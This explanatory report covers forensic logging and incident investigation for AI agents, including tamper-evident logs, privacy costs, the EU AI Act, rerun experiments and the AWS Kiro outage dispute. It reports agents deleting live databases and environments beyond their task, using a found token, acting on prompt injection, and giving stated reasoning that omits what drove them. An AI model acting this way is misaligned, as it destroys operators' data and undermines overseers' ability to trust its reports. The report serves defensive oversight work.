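This is good evidence that detailed logging needn't slow agents down much, but all 48 cases were attacks, so it is weak evidence about mistakes. Aegis also records the immediate caller better than it records the people and agents further up the chain.

The third test measured what an investigator can recover when the logs are gone. As each agent writes, the method slightly shifts its word choices in a secret pattern, so anyone with the key can later identify which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents working together, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test without any agent names, its score for attributing text to agents was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. Guessing at random among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so this result is impressive only if the measure is stricter than naming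 the agent. The method works only on text, so it might identify the agent that wrote a faulty report but not one that deleted a database.

The researchers acknowledge that none of the tests followed an incident from action to verdict in a single system. The five properties are therefore a sensible checklist, but nobody has yet shown that using it improves an investigation.

### A second list of fields

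*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and proposes a similar list of what to log: the task or instruction, the authority behind the call, the tool's inputs and outputs, the state of the delegation chain, the policy decision and any approval, and links showing which earlier information each step depended on.

Both papers include tool calls, results, approvals and delegation in what an agent's log should record. Many companies can't yet record delegation. Surapani and colleagues cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

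The dependency links would help most with mistakes, but Surapani and colleagues expect them to take more resources to record and search than any other field. They are also hard to obtain. A program can easily record that the migration notes were in the model's input when it chose a database, but recording whether the notes influenced the choice is difficult because the model processes all of its input together.

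Neither list includes the model version, the state before the change, or whether the change can be undone. This is probably because both papers are mainly about whether an action was authorised and who was responsible, which an auditor can often establish without those fields. Someone trying to explain or reverse a mistake needs all three.

### Making alterations visible

A tamper-evident log is built so that people can detect later changes to its entries. The usual method relies on a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. Hash chaining takes three steps:

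1. The logging program calculates a hash of the first entry.
2. It puts that hash into the second entry and calculates a hash of the whole second entry, and so on for every later entry. If eᵢ is the content of entry i and H is the hash function, then hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).
3. To check the log, an auditor recalculates every hash from the beginning and compares the last one with a copy kept somewhere else.

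Suppose someone changes LIVE to TEST in entry 412. The hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored in entry 413. The person could recalculate all the later hashes to hide the change, but the final hash would then differ from the auditor's separate copy. Without that copy, anyone able to rewrite the whole log could change entries or remove the last few without being detected.

Nian and colleagues rank a log's protection on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. At level 1, the system only allows new entries at the end. At level 2, the system links entries in a hash chain. At level 3, it also signs entries with a private key, so an outsider can check them without trusting the company's own system. A company can raise the level of old records by signing them later, but the signature can reveal only changes made after the signing.

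Hash chains also can't reveal that the logging program never recorded an event or that it recorded a false one. Nor can they restore a deleted entry, so the company needs a second copy of the log.

### Keeping the log away from the agent

Companies usually protect logs against people who want to hide something, but an agent can also destroy a log while doing an ordinary task. An agent asked to free up space on a full disk may delete the largest files, which are often logs. An agent repairing a server may restore last night's copy of the whole disk and overwrite everything the log has recorded since. At PocketOS, a log stored in the deleted volume would have disappeared along with the backups.

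NIST's control AU-9, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information*, requires organisations to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when any of these happens. But if an agent's service account includes permission to delete files in the log folder, the system will treat the deletion as authorised. The organisation therefore has to withhold that permission explicitly.

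It is safest to have a separate program write the entries and send them to storage that the agent's credentials can't access. Open Security Architecture lists an optional enhancement to AU-9 that uses write-once media, where nobody can overwrite an entry. For most companies, a separate account that only accepts new entries provides much of the same protection and is cheaper.

The agent shouldn't write its own entries either. In the retailer's case, it would honestly have recorded that it deleted an old test database, and an auditor with only that record would find nothing wrong.

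### What the log costs

Storage is the easiest cost to control, provided the company stores each item once. If its agents complete 20,000 tasks a day, with 100 tool calls per task and 5 kilobytes of results per call, the results take up 10 gigabytes a day, or about 1.8 terabytes in six months.

Many agents, however, send the model everything from the run so far with each call. If the log keeps a full copy of the model's input every time, it stores the first result 100 times, the second 99 times and so on. Each task takes 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) kilobytes, or about 25 megabytes. The total rises to roughly 500 gigabytes a day and 92 terabytes in six months. Developers can avoid this duplication by storing each result once and listing which results the model received in each call.

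A more serious problem is that a complete log will collect secrets in one place, including API tokens from the agent's web requests and any passwords in the files it reads. Another agent troubleshooting a login error might search the log and find a working token, as PocketOS's agent did with a token stored elsewhere. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log is also a high-value target for attackers.

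Personal data gets into the log in the same way. According to the AU-3 guidance reproduced by Open Security Architecture, a log of people's inputs can reveal information about them, and an optional enhancement limits the personal data in audit records. Agents make that data harder to limit because people instruct them in ordinary language. An employee who types "Move my Thursday meetings, I have a hospital appointment" has put health information into the log.

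The log also records employees' questions, mistakes and working hours, so a manager could use it to judge performance even if the company set it up to investigate deletions. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 sources, and only 9 clearly dealt with privacy or surveillance. They warn that more detailed logs can increase monitoring without helping anyone get an error corrected. Employees who feel watched may also switch to agents that the company hasn't registered, and the company would then have no record of what those agents did.

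### Keeping less, and what that loses

Each way of reducing these costs removes something that an investigator might need.

| Remedy | What it protects | What an investigation may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Redact secrets and names before storage | Passwords, customers, employees | The detail that explains a wrong recipient or a wrong token |
| Keep full records only for high-ranked actions | Storage and most personal data | The cause of a harm that the ranking treated as minor |
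| Delete full records early and keep summaries | Older personal data | Evidence about harm that people notice late |
| Restrict who can read the records | Employees' words | Time, if engineers have to wait for access |
| Encrypt sensitive fields | The contents of a stolen log | The whole field, if the company loses the key |

Redaction works better when it replaces each sensitive item with a consistent label than when it blanks the item out. If the log shows "token 17" in place of the token itself, an investigator can establish that the agent used a token created for another purpose, but nobody can use the log to gain access. Names can also get labels, with the key in a separate file, so that an investigator can tell if the agent sent one family's invoice to another. Redaction programs find tokens fairly reliably because tokens have a fixed format, but the programs easily miss a password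 in the middle of a sentence.

Removing personal data later conflicts with hash chaining, because any change to an entry breaks the chain. The company can avoid this by storing sensitive text separately and putting only its hash in the log, so that deleting the text leaves the chain intact. Someone could still identify a short item, such as a surname, by hashing a list of common surnames and looking for a match. To prevent this, the program should add a long random string to the item before hashing it, store the string with the text, and delete both together.

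Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full detail for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. The retailer could use its existing audit ranking to keep full records of deletions and payments for two years, and records of stock look-ups for thirty days. How long it keeps records should depend on how long people take to notice a mistake. If an agent deleted the rarely used stock-taking database, a record kept for six months could be gone before anyone noticed the data was missing.

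Another suggestion is differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that readers can't identify individuals. This would suit a monthly report on how often agents fail, but it doesn't help with investigating a single deletion, because the investigator needs the exact facts.

Restricting access to the log probably protects employees best, because the information remains available for investigations. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving different people different views of the same record, connected by one identifier. An engineer might see the tool calls and software versions, while a customer whose booking an agent cancelled would see only that action, who was responsible and how to have it corrected. The company should also decide in advance who can open the full record and for what purpose, and log each access. Approval has to take minutes if a database must be restored within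 48 hours.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as Surapani and colleagues summarise it, requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to record events automatically over their lifetime so that people can trace how they operated. The Act leaves the technical design to the companies, so it doesn't mandate hash chains or the particular fields described here.

Article 19 covers providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, and Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use it. Providers and deployers must keep the automatically generated logs that they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor how the system operates, assign competent people to oversee it, and inform workers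 before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

Many agents fall outside these rules. The retailer's clean-up agent almost certainly does, because the Act's high-risk fields are areas such as employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be covered. Even in a listed field, Article 6(3) exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work. The exemption applies only if the system doesn't materially influence the outcome, and never if it profiles people. An agent that files job applications by date might qualify.

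The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to personal data in any agent's log, whatever the agent's risk class. Surapani and colleagues note that the GDPR requires organisations to document a lawful basis for processing personal data and to give people access to data about themselves. If the administrator asks the retailer for his data, the retailer may have to find everything he typed to the clean-up agent and remove other people's details before handing it over.

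## Finding out what went wrong after an incident

The retailer's investigators can use a good log to find out how the agent deleted the supplier database. They still have to establish why, because the right repair depends on the cause. If the agent confused two names, a clearer instruction could prevent a repeat. That wouldn't help if an outsider had planted a command in the migration notes, but checking the notes for planted commands could.

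### Five causes and the evidence for each

| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent pursued the right goal, but one step conflicts with the information it had, or that information was false | The agent makes the same choice when the information is correct and hard to confuse | Correct the information, and have the tool check the target before it acts |
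| Misgeneralisation | The agent follows the same wrong rule in many runs, whenever a situation differs from its usual ones in a particular way | The choice rarely recurs, or a clearer instruction prevents it | Keep the agent out of such situations until retraining and new tests show that it can handle them |
| Misread instruction | The wording has two reasonable readings, and the agent's actions fit the unintended one | The agent does the same when the wording has only one reading | Reword the instruction, and have the agent list its targets for approval |
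| Prompt injection | The agent read a command from an outsider and then acted on it | The agent's full input contains no such command, or it does the same without it | Block the source, and check which other agents read it |
| Deliberate use | Someone asked for the harm, or arranged names, files or permissions to produce it | Records from before the incident show an ordinary purpose and no preparation | Limit the person's access and refer the case to the insider-risk team |

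A person's mistake can cause an agent's error. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Claude Code erased a live website and its database while an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, was using it to update the site. A set-up mistake on his new laptop had given the automation wrong information about which systems were real and which were duplicates to clean up. The goal of cleaning up duplicates was reasonable, so the remedy was to correct the set-up and restore the checks that Grigorev said he had removed by letting the agent make and execute the changes itself.

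When an agent misreads an administrator's instruction and deletes the wrong databases, investigators need to know what the administrator meant. His memory is weak evidence, because he now knows what happened and has a reason to remember a clearer request. A migration plan written the week before is better evidence. Investigators can also show the instruction to a few colleagues who haven't heard about the incident and ask which databases they would delete. If half of them choose the wrong ones, the wording was at fault.

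Investigators can attribute an incident to prompt injection only if the agent read a planted command and then took an action that matches it. Finding the command isn't enough, since the agent may have ignored it. Investigators should examine the raw text the agent received, because a web page or email can contain words that a person looking at the screen won't see.

Deliberate misuse is the hardest cause to rule out from the trace alone. A person who wants to destroy a database can give the agent an ambiguous instruction on purpose, and the trace will look like an honest misreading. Most of the useful evidence is outside the trace, such as a recent change to the database's name, a rehearsal on a test system, or a copy of the data made the night before.

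The causes can also combine. If an ambiguous instruction only causes trouble because the agent has a bad habit from training, the retailer should fix both the instruction and the habit.

### Preserving the evidence and building a timeline

The first steps, described earlier, are to suspend the agent's token, copy the logs and start restoring the data. Before overwriting anything, engineers should also take a snapshot of the damaged system, the agent's saved notes and the exact documents it read. They should note the model version and ask the supplier how long it will remain available, because they will need that version for tests.

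Investigators should preserve the trace before anyone questions the agent in its original session. Each question adds text to the conversation, and an agent that can still use its tools may respond by trying to repair the damage.

Investigators then correct for differences between the systems' clocks and put all the events into one timeline. They look for the first wrong step, which may come well before the damage. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), points out that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by taking further actions based on it. If an agent wrongly concludes that a server is broken, restarts it and then deletes it, a new rule against deletion would limit future damage but wouldn't fix the faulty diagnosis.

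If the timeline shows no approval before the deletion, nobody may have approved it, or the system may have failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be needed to tell which happened. Without them, investigators can ask the supposed approver whether they approved the deletion and check whether the log contains approvals from other runs that day.

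### Rerunning the task

The trace shows only what the agent did once, so investigators repeat the task in an isolated copy of the system to learn what the agent tends to do. They use the same instruction, documents, model and software. The copy should have no working tokens for live systems, and its email tool should save messages without sending them. Its clock should show the date of the original run, or the agent may judge different databases to be "old".

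A single rerun proves little because a language model's output is normally partly random, so the same input can lead to different tool calls. Suppose the clean-up agent deletes the wrong database in 6% of runs. One rerun has a 94% chance of not reproducing the mistake, and ten reruns still have a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰). Investigators need 49 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

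They then change one thing at a time to see what affects the failure rate. This takes more runs than people might expect. Suppose the agent fails in 3 of 50 runs with the original names and in none of 50 after someone renames the test copy. If renaming had no effect, all three failures would fall in the first group about 12% of the time. With 200 runs of each version, 12 failures against none would be much more convincing, because that split would occur by chance less than once in 4,000 times.

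The retailer's results might look like this:

| Version of the task | Wrong deletions in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 12 |
| Instruction names the test copy | 11 |
| Migration notes retyped from their visible text | 13 |
| Test copy given a very different name | 0 |
| Previous model version | 5 |

A clearer instruction made almost no difference, which suggests the agent hadn't misread the original. Retyping the notes would have removed any hidden command, but the agent still failed. Renaming the test copy stopped the failures, so the agent was probably confusing the two names. The same pattern could appear if the agent had learned to treat similar names as versions of one database, and investigators would have to try other pairs of names to check. The previous model did better, but two equally reliable models would differ that much by chance roughly one time in seven, so the retailer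 shouldn't conclude from this result that the update was to blame.

A program can check which database was deleted, so nobody has to read all 1,000 traces. But changing one thing at a time can miss a failure that needs two conditions together, such as similar names and an urgent deadline. A rare mistake may also not recur in 200 reruns. Investigators then have to rely on the original trace, and the company should focus on making the action reversible.

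Rerunning the agent can't show whether a person meant harm either. If the agent carries out a harmful request in every run, that shows only that it follows the request reliably.

### The agent's own account

When an investigator asks an agent why it deleted a database, as PocketOS's founder did, the language model generates a new answer from the text in its input, which may include the conversation, the tool calls and any reasoning it wrote at the time. It has no separate memory of the decision. The wording of the question can also shape the answer. If the investigator asks "Why did you ignore the rule?", the agent may give a reason for ignoring the rule even if it never received that rule.

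In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's explanation with its internal calculations. They found that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 by using one pathway to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit. When they asked how it had got the answer, it instead described the school method of carrying the one.

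Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, because it can influence the action, but it can still omit what mattered. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and studied the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and an exam question is much simpler than a long task with tools, so these percentages may not apply to the retailer's agent. But the result is a good reason not to rule out prompt injection just because the agent's reasoning never mentions the planted command.

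More recently, Shi and DiFranzo warned about relying on the agent's account, because the system that acted may also write the explanation and the check used to justify its action. Only 4 of the 63 sources they examined clearly described a checker independent of the agent.

An agent's explanation can still provide leads. If the agent says it believed the database was unused, investigators can check whether it ever looked up the date of last use. They can also give the saved trace to ten fresh copies of the agent, with the tools switched off, and ask each the same neutral question. If the copies give four different reasons, none deserves much confidence. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all ten copies are the same model reading the same text. A different model that had no part in the decision may also give an equally plausible explanation from the trace.

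### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

Companies can also disagree about the cause even when most of the facts are settled. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage mentioned earlier happened in December 2025 and affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent.

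The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

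Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that a role (a set of permissions) was misconfigured, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. According to Amazon, the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, which fits the newspaper's report. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence", so it accepts that they were involved. It described the event as brief but gave no duration.

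Amazon also acknowledges a second incident but disputes where it happened. Employees told the newspaper that it involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". According to *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

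The main dispute is about what counts as the cause. The misconfigured role explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. Narrower permissions would probably have prevented the outage, and so would a different action by the agent. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same change, but this doesn't show that a person would have. Amazon could test this by giving Kiro and experienced engineers the original fault in isolated copies of the environment, with the same permissions, and counting how often each deletes the environment.

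Outsiders also need to know what the engineer asked for and whether anyone approved the deletion. In its statement, Amazon says that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but not whether it did so in this case. "User error" would be a fair description if the engineer approved a clear request to delete a live environment, but if Kiro never asked, someone would have to explain why. The public evidence supports Amazon's claim about access but doesn't rule out that AI contributed to the incident.

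Both accounts have weaknesses, since the newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro to customers. Amazon's handling of later outages adds to the uncertainty. Nolan reports that internal documents for a March 2026 meeting originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". He also cites CNBC's report that the reference to AI was gone before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Amazon may have deleted the reference to correct a mistake or to protect a product. Companies can make such changes easier to judge by keeping every draft of an incident report and recording the reason for each change.

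### Disciplinary inquiry and blameless review

A company holds a disciplinary inquiry to decide whether someone broke a rule, whether they knew it, and what penalty is appropriate. This suits a case where an employee used an agent to destroy data. Because the employee could lose their job, the company should tell them what it suspects and let them respond.

In a blameless review, investigators try to learn why each action seemed reasonable at the time and what would make the same mistake less likely. The people involved describe what they did without facing punishment for an honest mistake. An administrator might then admit that he and his colleagues always approve deletions without reading the list. The company needs to know this to fix its approval step, but he would be foolish to volunteer it in a disciplinary inquiry.

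In the Kiro case, a review that stopped at "user error" would miss the conditions in which the engineer was working. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and tracked adoption closely. Nobody has shown that this goal contributed to the outage, but a reviewer should ask whether it encouraged engineers to give the agent work they would otherwise have done themselves. Amazon says it reviews errors to learn from them, regardless of their effect on customers. After this outage, it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Peer review would help prevent harm from either a careless engineer or an agent that goes beyond its task, so its introduction doesn't show which was at fault.

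Until a company knows whether anyone intended harm, it can promise only that it won't punish honest mistakes. It can explain that this promise doesn't cover deliberate harm or knowing breaches of important rules, and stop the review if evidence of either appears. A separate team should then conduct the disciplinary inquiry.

People may still be responsible for careless choices when nobody intended harm. Suppose a manager switched off the approval step to save time, although company policy required it. She didn't want to lose the database, but she knowingly removed a protection against losing it. An administrator who followed the policy and wrote an ordinary instruction is much less responsible. It helps to ask whether another competent employee with the same information and under the same pressure would probably have done the same. If so, replacing the employee won't prevent another incident.

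The company also has to repair the damage even if no employee was careless, because it chose to use the agent, gave it access and benefits from its work. A customer who loses a booking shouldn't have to prove which employee or supplier was at fault before the company restores it. The company can later seek compensation from a supplier whose faulty tool contributed to the loss.

Somebody must have the authority to demand these repairs. Shi and DiFranzo describe accountability as a procedure in which someone answers to a body that can question them, judge what they did and require a correction. A log only provides evidence for that procedure. Only one of the 63 sources they sampled clearly provided a way to challenge an agent's action. The retailer could make a senior manager who doesn't run any agents responsible for hearing complaints, including those from customers who never dealt with an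 agent.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents contributed to the harm. According to Nian and colleagues, recent work on delegation covers who is permitted to act, but tracing who caused an outcome across several agents is still largely an open problem. It can help to rerun the incident with one agent's output replaced by a correct version and check whether the harm still occurs. If it doesn't, the company could have prevented the harm at that point, but reruns may reveal several such points.

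### A data standard built around people

Companies learn more from incidents if they can compare them. Insider-risk researchers at CERT, part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), developed the Insider Incident Data Exchange Standard (IIDES) for this purpose. GovEvents' *New Data Exchange Standard Eases Insider Incident Data Collection* says the standard lets practitioners build, maintain, anonymise and share insider cases. The SEI also publishes software for creating IIDES records.

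The retailer could describe much of its incident in IIDES:

| Part of the record | Entry for the supplier database | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Incident type | Unintentional, accidental | Well, but too broad |
| Technique | Deleted critical data | Well |
| Outcome | Data deleted | Well |
| Insider | The administrator or the agent | Badly |
| Investigation event | Evidence found | Well, but most other events assume a human suspect |
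| Model version, instruction, delegation | No dedicated field | Free text only |

CMU SEI's *incident-type-vocab* includes a category for insiders who cause harm without malicious intent, but *incident-subtype-vocab* divides it only into negligence and accidents. An AI agent's errors, misgeneralisations and misread instructions would probably all count as accidents. A prompt injection might too, since the agent is tricked much like an employee who opens a phishing email. A researcher searching the records for misread instructions couldn't separate them from other accidents.

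Some of the wording also assumes an attack. In CMU SEI's *technique-vocab*, the entry for using one's own account describes an insider who uses granted access "to commit their attack". The entry for deleting critical data has no such wording and would suit an agent's mistake. CMU SEI's *investigation-vocab* lists events such as interviewing the insider, obtaining an admission and searching a home or workplace. An agent's explanation after an incident might look like an admission in this scheme, but it is much less reliable.

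The main difficulty is that CMU SEI's *PYIIDES package*, the software for creating these records, defines an insider as a kind of person. A person's fields include age, marital status and number of children, and an insider also has fields for motive, psychological issues and substance use during the incident. Only the insider's role in the incident is required, so the retailer could enter the clean-up agent as an insider and leave the personal fields blank. The record would be valid but misleading, because anyone counting human insiders would also count the agent.

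If the retailer entered the administrator as the insider instead, the record would list him as the actor in a deletion he didn't choose. The agent would appear only in the comments, so a search for incidents involving a particular model could easily miss it.

The software lets the company give each action a time, a place in the sequence and a free-text description, and name another framework as the source of its categories. The retailer could therefore store the order of the agent's tool calls and use its own list of agent failures. Other companies would need to use the same list to compare their cases with the retailer's.

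A better solution would be to add an agent as a separate type of actor, with fields for its model and software versions, its instruction and the person who delegated the task. The cause should have its own field, which starts as "unknown" and allows more than one answer. *Extensions to Carnegie-Mellon University's Malicious Insider Ontology to Model Human Error* set a precedent by adding new types of actors and actions to an earlier Carnegie Mellon scheme for describing malicious insiders, so that it could also describe mistakes by users and system administrators.
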